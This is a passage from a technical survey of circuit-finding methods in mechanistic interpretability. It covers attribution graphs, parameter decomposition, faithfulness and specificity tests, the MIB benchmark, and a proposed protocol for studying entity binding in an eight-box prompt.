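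For a given prompt, the researchers connect the active features in an attribution graph. They hold the attention weights and LayerNorm scaling at their values on that prompt. This makes each feature's effect on another feature's input linear, so they can calculate each edge directly. They then prune the graph to the features that contribute most to the answer. The transcoder predicts MLP outputs imperfectly, so the researchers add an error term for each output to match the original model. These error terms can influence the answer, but nobody knows what they represent.

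Without such corrections, the largest transcoder model in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same next token as the original model on only about half of the prompts. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are selected successes. A feature can also match a block's output without matching how the model computed it, so the researchers check their graphs by intervening on the original model.

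For entity binding, the fixed attention weights are the most serious limitation. In the box task, the graph could show information about "apple" moving from its place in the list to the end of the prompt. It wouldn't explain why a head attended to "apple" rather than "computer", which is the whole problem the model has to solve. Anthropic researchers later developed a way to break attention scores down into pairs of features, which partly addresses this.

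### Splitting up the weights

Features describe activations, but a model's procedures are in its weights. Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights themselves into parts. In the method that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, each part has the same shape as the full set of weights and may include pieces of many heads and MLP blocks. The parts must add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Here is a small example:

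$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 0)$ uses only the first part and $(0, 1)$ only the second, so deleting the unused part doesn't change the output. In a trained network, the parts wouldn't line up with the rows and columns like this, so the method has to find them.

A later version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, also from 2025, takes less compute. It splits each weight matrix into pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, and learns which pieces each input needs. It then shrinks the other pieces by random amounts and checks whether the output stays the same. This test is more demanding than deleting them all at once because it covers many combinations of partial removal.

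Parameter decomposition suits mechanisms that spread over many components, since one part can include some of the weights from each. It could also separate two mechanisms that share a head. But the original demonstrations used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The method also assumes that each input needs few parts, so it may merge many small contributions that are actually separate.

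Researchers can also train a model so that its ordinary units are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. On simple tasks with Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The sparse models are less capable for their size, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the circuits harder to interpret. The results show that small circuits can do such tasks, but an ordinary model may do them differently.

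### Operations that move between tasks

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) provide the most direct test of whether heads are the right units. They identify an operation by how it transforms a state, regardless of which components carry it out. They first tried this on small transformers compiled from known programs. Each transformer rearranged a sequence, for example by reversing it, and the same rearrangement was sometimes carried out through different internal routes.

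Chen and colleagues fitted a linear map for each of 12 rearrangements, from the state before it to the state after it. They then tested whether one map could serve for both rearrangements in each pair. This test correctly determined whether the two were the same operation in all 66 pairs. Comparing which attention heads they used gave the right answer for only 33 pairs, no better than guessing.

In pretrained models, they studied a task that resembles looking up an object in a box. The prompt contains a table of records, such as people with their jobs and cities, and a request for one field of the first or last record. They hypothesized that the model solves the task in two steps: SELECT produces a reference to a record, and LOAD uses the reference to fetch the requested field.

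To test it, they took the state after SELECT from a prompt about Alice's job and put it into a prompt with a different table and a query for Bob's city. The model would give Alice's job from the first prompt if the state held the answer, or Alice's city from the second table if it held a reference to her record. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B gave Alice's city every time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time. In Qwen and Gemma, the reference also distinguished two records with the same name more than 91% of the time, so it was more than a copy of the name. It might still be little more than a code for "first" or "last", because the task never queries a record in the middle.

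Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models use these subspaces in ordinary processing. They took pairs of prompts with different answers and swapped only the part of the activation inside the subspace. In Qwen and Gemma, the answer switched 89% to 99% of the time. When they swapped only the part outside the subspace, it switched at most 0.6% of the time.

This is good evidence that the subspace is sufficient and that nothing outside it is, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, swapping everything except the misleading direction gives $h = (4, -1, 5)$ and an output of 3, the same as before the swap, so the misleading direction would pass this test. It would also pass a comparison with the whole vector, because swapping either one changes the output from 3 to 5.

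To connect operations from different tasks, Chen and colleagues learned LOAD from record tables, ADD from arithmetic and COMPARE from comparisons of quantities. For each operation, they also learned how to convert its inputs and outputs to and from a common format. They then held the operations and conversions fixed and combined them on a new task, in which the model must look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold.

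| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Three linked operations | 81% | 81% |
| COMPARE alone, given the correct internal state | 90% | 80% |
| Model answers directly | 33% | 32% |
| Model writes out its reasoning | 100% | 100% |

Qwen's linked operations were always right when the result was above or below the threshold, but only 42% of the time when it was equal. Gemma's were always right on equal values and 72% of the time on the others. Redirecting LOAD to a different sensor changed the final answer to the one implied by that sensor's reading 99% of the time in Qwen and 92% in Gemma. The later operations therefore use the particular value they receive. Transferring raw activations between tasks without the common format never worked.

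Longer chains were less reliable because each step introduced a few errors. When the values differed, Qwen was right 99% of the time with two operations and 85% with ten. Qwen could also write the correct sequence of operations for all 400 questions, but an external program still ran each operation in turn. These experiments show that the operations work together when someone connects them, but not that the model chains them by itself in a single run. Its poor direct answers suggest that it doesn't do so reliably.

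### Five kinds of unit on one box prompt

Suppose we used each approach to explain why a model completes "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q … Box F contains the" with "apple".

| Approach | What it would return | What it assumes | Tests on many entities or ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | A subspace at one layer and token for a named variable, such as the position of Box F | The researcher has guessed the right variable, and a rotation can isolate it | Pronouns with two people and conflicting cues |
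| Attribution graph | Features leading from the words in the prompt to "apple" | The transcoder's features match the model's own steps, and attention needs no explanation | Garden-path sentences, but with ordinary sparse features |
| Parameter decomposition | The parts of the weights that this prompt needs | Each prompt needs only a few parts | Neither in the original toy models |
| Sparse weights | A small circuit in a specially trained model | Ordinary models use a similar procedure | Short code tasks, with few items to track |
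| *Latent Assembly* | SELECT, LOAD and the reference passed between them | The task consists of separate steps with a simple state in between | Tables of records, but only the first or last record |

The approaches could all be right about the same model. LOAD might use a subspace that DAS can find, while the weights that implement it are spread across a dozen heads. The variable would then be concentrated even though the components were distributed, so the number of heads would be a poor guide to how complicated the mechanism is.

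Longer lists are a harder case. If the positional, lexical and reflexive routes all contribute, DAS needs a separate variable for each, and prompts in which the three routes select different records. Even then, two of the subspaces may be hard to tell apart, as in the pronoun study. An attribution graph could represent the three routes without anyone specifying them in advance, but much of the difference between them is in where the heads attend, which the standard graph takes as given. *Latent Assembly* might treat all three as one reference, because they normally select the same record.

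Ambiguous text makes it difficult even to write the algorithm that DAS needs. The algorithm has to specify the model's answer after a swap, but "The chef cut the pizza with the" has two acceptable answers. A researcher could use a variable for the current reading and train the swap to reproduce the other prompt's next-word probabilities instead of a single word. This would work if the model represents only one reading at a time. If it represents both, the variable has to record the weight of each, and a swap that turns "olives" into "knife" wouldn't show which kind of variable the model has.

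## How can a circuit for a complex task be tested?

Most circuit studies rely mainly on faithfulness, which tests whether a circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. But a circuit can pass this test even if the intact model does the task another way, uses the same components for every task, or uses different components on different prompts.

A less accurate circuit can get a higher faithfulness score than a more accurate one. When researchers replace the values outside a circuit, the components inside it receive inputs they would never get in a normal run. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They made variants of published circuits, including the one for IOI, by swapping some components for others while keeping the circuit the same size. On one set of 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's probabilities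 matched the full model's. On another 100, they measured accuracy by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, for Greater-Than, a correct answer).

When the replacement values came from other prompts, the more faithful of two variants gave worse answers in 4% to 8% of pairs, depending on the task. When the values were zeros, this happened in 53% of pairs on Greater-Than, so choosing the more faithful circuit was slightly worse than choosing at random. In those pairs, the more faithful circuit's accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the more faithful one gave worse answers in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with values from other prompts.

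Some of these reversals may be noise. In the 4% to 8% of pairs, the average shortfall was only 1 to 4 points, which is small for a test of 100 prompts. Still, more than 300 reversals were of at least 5 points. Geng and colleagues corrected 96 of 100 misrankings by restoring some of the intact model's signals. They had selected those 100 cases, so the result is good evidence that context distortion can cause misranking, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

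### Five further tests

| Test | Procedure | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the circuit from the full model, and compare with removing random components of the same number and type | The circuit works by itself, but the model doesn't depend on it |
| Specificity | Measure how much the removal damages other tasks | The circuit consists of parts that every task needs |
| Consistency | Find a circuit for each prompt and count how many parts recur | The circuit is an average that fits no single prompt |
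| Transfer | Try the circuit on variants of the task | The circuit fits only one template |
| Same-kind replacement | Replace the circuit's values with those from other prompts of the same kind | The circuit supplies a constant signal, as the neurons in the capital-city experiment did |

A circuit can fail a test without being wrong. A faithful circuit can fail the necessity test because the model has a second circuit for the same task, and a circuit that fails to transfer may only be too small for a harder variant.

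The specificity test depends on which other tasks are chosen. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in the formal language Lean. Some proofs needed a single rule, such as combining proofs of *p* and *q* into a proof of "*p* and *q*". Others needed two, such as proving "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" from the same facts. In a model with most of its weights set to zero, Sheng and Fu removed the components in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy fell on combined proofs but stayed mostly intact on single-rule ones. An unrelated task would have been a weaker control because it couldn't distinguish an effect on combining rules from an effect on applying them.

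Sheng and Fu also found that consistency can be an artefact of how ties are broken. The ten highest-scoring heads in two of their models overlapped heavily, but many heads had equal scores and the software broke ties in a fixed order. With ties broken at random, the overlap fell sharply.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured consistency, necessity and specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and challenging science questions from the ARC benchmark.

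For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was every unit that appeared in at least half of these. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with MLP neurons, and repeated both with another attribution method, RelP. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They defined necessity as

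$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random units} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model's accuracy is 90% when intact, 75% with random units removed and 30% with the circuit removed, necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. Specificity was tested by removing a task's own circuit, then each of the other five tasks' circuits, and comparing the resulting drops in accuracy on the first task. The gap is the difference between these drops, in percentage points.

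| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recurred from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but most of their neurons changed with the prompt. Both kinds of circuit were necessary for most tasks, but neither was necessary for Boolean logic, and removing the neuron circuit for IOI didn't change accuracy on IOI.

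The lack of specificity mostly concerns MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, and a circuit with 10% of the components has room for 23. MLP blocks made up over 90% of the circuits that EAP-IG found in the Gemma models, so any two tasks had to share most of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Removing MLP blocks can also do so much damage that no difference between tasks is left to measure. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting just the first MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts removed the model's ability to do any of the tasks they tested. The 72-head circuit for the box task contains no MLP blocks, so it could be more specific than these circuits.

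Low consistency among neurons is also weak evidence that a mechanism is distributed. A model could follow one procedure on every prompt and still use different neurons for "Mary" and "Anna". The 10% quota may also lower consistency, since it puts 23,000 to 35,000 neurons in each prompt's circuit, many of which may do very little. But consistency was still far lower for neurons than for components when Li and Subramani used only the top 1%.

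At 3.9%, roughly 900 to 2,700 neurons, depending on the model, recur in at least half the prompts, which is less than 1% of the total. Removing a task's recurring neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's recurring neurons did. This is consistent with a small stable core, plus neurons whose involvement depends on the prompt's particular words. Li and Subramani didn't get circuits that were both specific and consistent by using sparse autoencoder features either. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

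The attribution method affected the circuit more than the task did. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

Kill and net are Vaidyanathan and colleagues' names for the removal and specificity scores on which they compared JuntaLearner with other methods. If $Y_{\text{removed}}$ is the average output when only the circuit has its corrupted values, then

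$$\text{kill} = \frac{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{removed}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{none}}}$$

The kill score is 1 minus the faithfulness of all the components outside the circuit. For the 26-head IOI circuit, the knockout results from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* give a kill score of 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29 and a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61. The model depends heavily on these heads, but they reproduce only part of its performance when the other heads carry corrupted values.

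Net subtracts the average damage to the other tasks:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \text{mean of } \max(0, \text{kill}_j) \text{ over the other tasks } j$$

If a circuit's kill score is 1.29 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others, the 1.29 counts as 1 and the −0.2 counts as 0. The four other scores then average 0.1, so net is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from a version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but net was negative for three, meaning that removing those circuits damaged other tasks more, on average, than their own.

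Each method ranks components and can produce circuits of many sizes, so researchers also need a way to summarise the scores. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses two summaries of faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. Circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does get a better CPR but a worse CMD.

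Both summaries use a linear scale for size, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the components account for half the score and those with less than 1% account for almost none of it. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit includes every component. The circuit recognition score (CRS) of Vaidyanathan and colleagues uses a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. It also caps the score at 1 for every size, and can summarise kill and net as well as faithfulness.

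The choice can change which ranking scores higher. The table compares two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest circuits built from one ranking recover some of the behaviour, while those built from the other recover none until they include about 1% of the components, after which the score rises above 1.

| Summary | Early recovery | Late recovery | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
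| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 | Late |
| CMD | 0.06 | 0.05 | Late |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 | Early |

CRS is more useful for finding a small circuit, but because it is capped, it doesn't show overshoot. A circuit that leaves out every component working against the right answer can still get the maximum score, so researchers should report CMD too.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables inside activations. The tasks include IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and challenging ARC questions. The variable track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. *MIB* tests a pretrained model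 on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

None of the tasks involves long lists of entities or ambiguous text. The closest is the colour task, in which the prompt might state that a box is brown and list four lettered options. The model has to match "brown" to its letter, so it must distinguish four pairs of colours and letters. But there are only 110 prompts for finding the circuit and 50 in each test set.

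Matryoshka Attribution has the best CPR result for circuits, with an average of 5.6. It beat the runner-up by 46% to 343% on every combination of model and task. Other methods lead on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a competition on the benchmark's private test set. The best method for each combination scored between 0.00 and 0.18, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings. Averaging several attribution methods and discarding edges whose effect changes sign between samples both worked well.

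Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a closeness score for Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits of whole components, which converts to an average CMD of about 0.92. Matryoshka Attribution leads on CPR, but it may therefore do worse than a random ranking on CMD. However, the two tests used different prompts, and the random figures may not be for whole components.

In the variable track, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS worked best and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. The one team that entered this track in the 2025 competition improved the results with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Some caution is necessary, because a sufficiently flexible map can find a variable that the model doesn't use.

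A method can also score well in either track without explaining the whole circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing circuit benchmarks only test whether a method finds the right components, and introduces a benchmark that tests whether anyone can explain what those components do.

### Models with a known answer

For most tasks, nobody knows the complete mechanism in a pretrained model, so there is no reference to check a circuit against. The IOI circuit is the closest available, but the researchers who identified it found it incomplete. One alternative is to build a model with a known mechanism. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know what every component does.

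These models separate their variables too cleanly to test methods for distributed mechanisms. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction of every component in 129 such models. In 99 of them, it was zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Tracr gives each variable separate directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts, such as when it compares two counts. A method that ignores interaction could score perfectly on most of these models and still fail on GPT-2 small.

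InterpBench is a set of more realistic small transformers trained so that swapping activations in chosen components has the effect that a known program predicts. But the training also stops the other components from affecting the output, so it discourages the backups and duplicate circuits that make real models difficult to analyze.

Search methods still make errors on these models. On MIB's InterpBench model, the best attribution method in the competition's results scored 0.81, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.44 for the random one. Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues found that, with zeros as replacements, 72% of their altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness than the known circuit, even though they matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

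A test model for several entities would need at least:

- A task with an adjustable number of entities, so that researchers can lengthen the list without changing anything else.
- More than one way to look up an entity, such as by position and by name, with mismatched lists on which these give different answers.
- Some functions spread over many heads, including backups that respond only when another head fails.
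- Variables that share directions in the residual stream, and later components that respond to thresholds.
- An answer key that lists every acceptable circuit. If any six of ten heads are enough, a method shouldn't lose points for choosing a different six.

No existing model seems to meet all of these conditions. Sheng and Fu know the structure of their proofs but not how their transformers solve them. Other researchers have built a one-layer transformer with known AND, OR and ADDER gates. That model has redundancy but not entity binding. A reasonable next step would be to train a model as in InterpBench, but on a program with two lookup procedures and a deliberate backup for each.

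### A protocol for eight boxes

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama-3.1-8B completes "Box F contains the" after a list of eight boxes. The thresholds below are only suggestions, but the researcher should set thresholds before seeing the results.

1. Write prompts that ask about each of the eight positions equally often, with 200 held-out prompts per position. An accuracy of 50% then has a margin of error of about 7 points. Check that the model gets at least 75% right at every position.
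2. Make three kinds of corrupted prompt. One asks about a different box in the same list, to find the heads that locate the object. Another keeps the question but changes the object in that box, to find the heads that retrieve it. The third uses mismatched lists to separate the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.
3. Search for a circuit at each position, three times on fresh prompts, and keep the heads that appear in most runs. Use one method that looks for heads that preserve the behaviour and another that looks for heads whose removal breaks it. JuntaLearner takes about 15 minutes per run on this model, so its 24 runs would take about six hours for each kind of corrupted prompt.
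4. On the held-out prompts, measure faithfulness and kill. Compare kill with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers, and measure net on unrelated tasks.
5. Find a circuit for prompts with only one box. Remove the heads that belong to the eight-box circuit but not to this one. If they keep the boxes apart, the one-box prompts should mostly survive.
6. Replace the circuit's values with those from prompts that ask about the same position but have different boxes and objects. Heads that carry only the position should leave the answer unchanged, while heads that carry the object should change it. Then use prompts that ask about another position. If a head matters when set to zero but neither replacement has an effect, it probably supplies a constant signal.
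7. Test each position's circuit on the other seven positions.
8. Search again among the heads outside the circuit. If this finds a second circuit, remove each one separately and then both together.

| Conclusion | Faithfulness and transfer | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| One compact circuit | About 40 heads (4%) score 0.9 to 1.1 at all eight positions, and the second search finds nothing above 0.5 | Kill is at least 0.8, and at most 0.1 for random heads |
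| Redundant circuits | Two sets with few heads in common both score 0.9 to 1.1 at all positions | Kill is about 0.1 for either set and 0.9 for both together |
| Several mechanisms | Circuits for different positions fail on each other in both directions, even after the researcher enlarges them | Removing one circuit damages mainly its own positions |
| No verdict | Repeated searches find circuits that behave differently, or scores are far above 1 | Random heads do similar damage, or the result depends on the replacement values |

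Redundant copies of one mechanism and several different mechanisms can look the same on ordinary prompts. If one set of heads finds the apple by position and another finds it by the name of the box, either set alone may be enough, and the removal results will match the second row. The mismatched lists can distinguish the two cases. The researcher patches each set separately while holding the other at values that don't favour any answer. If patching either set leads to the object in the same position, the sets are probably duplicates. If patching one leads to the object in that position and patching the other leads to the object in the named box, they are different mechanisms.

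The several-mechanisms row also covers only mechanisms that divide the positions between them. If all three mechanisms are active at every position and only their relative contributions vary, one circuit may pass every test for a compact circuit. The researcher would then need the mismatched lists to discover that the circuit does more than one thing.

Faithfulness and kill might instead both rise slowly until the circuit contains several hundred heads. If different search methods gave similar curves, this would be evidence against a compact circuit and suggest that many heads each contribute a little. If one method needed 40 heads and another needed 400, the larger number would reflect the search method more than the model.
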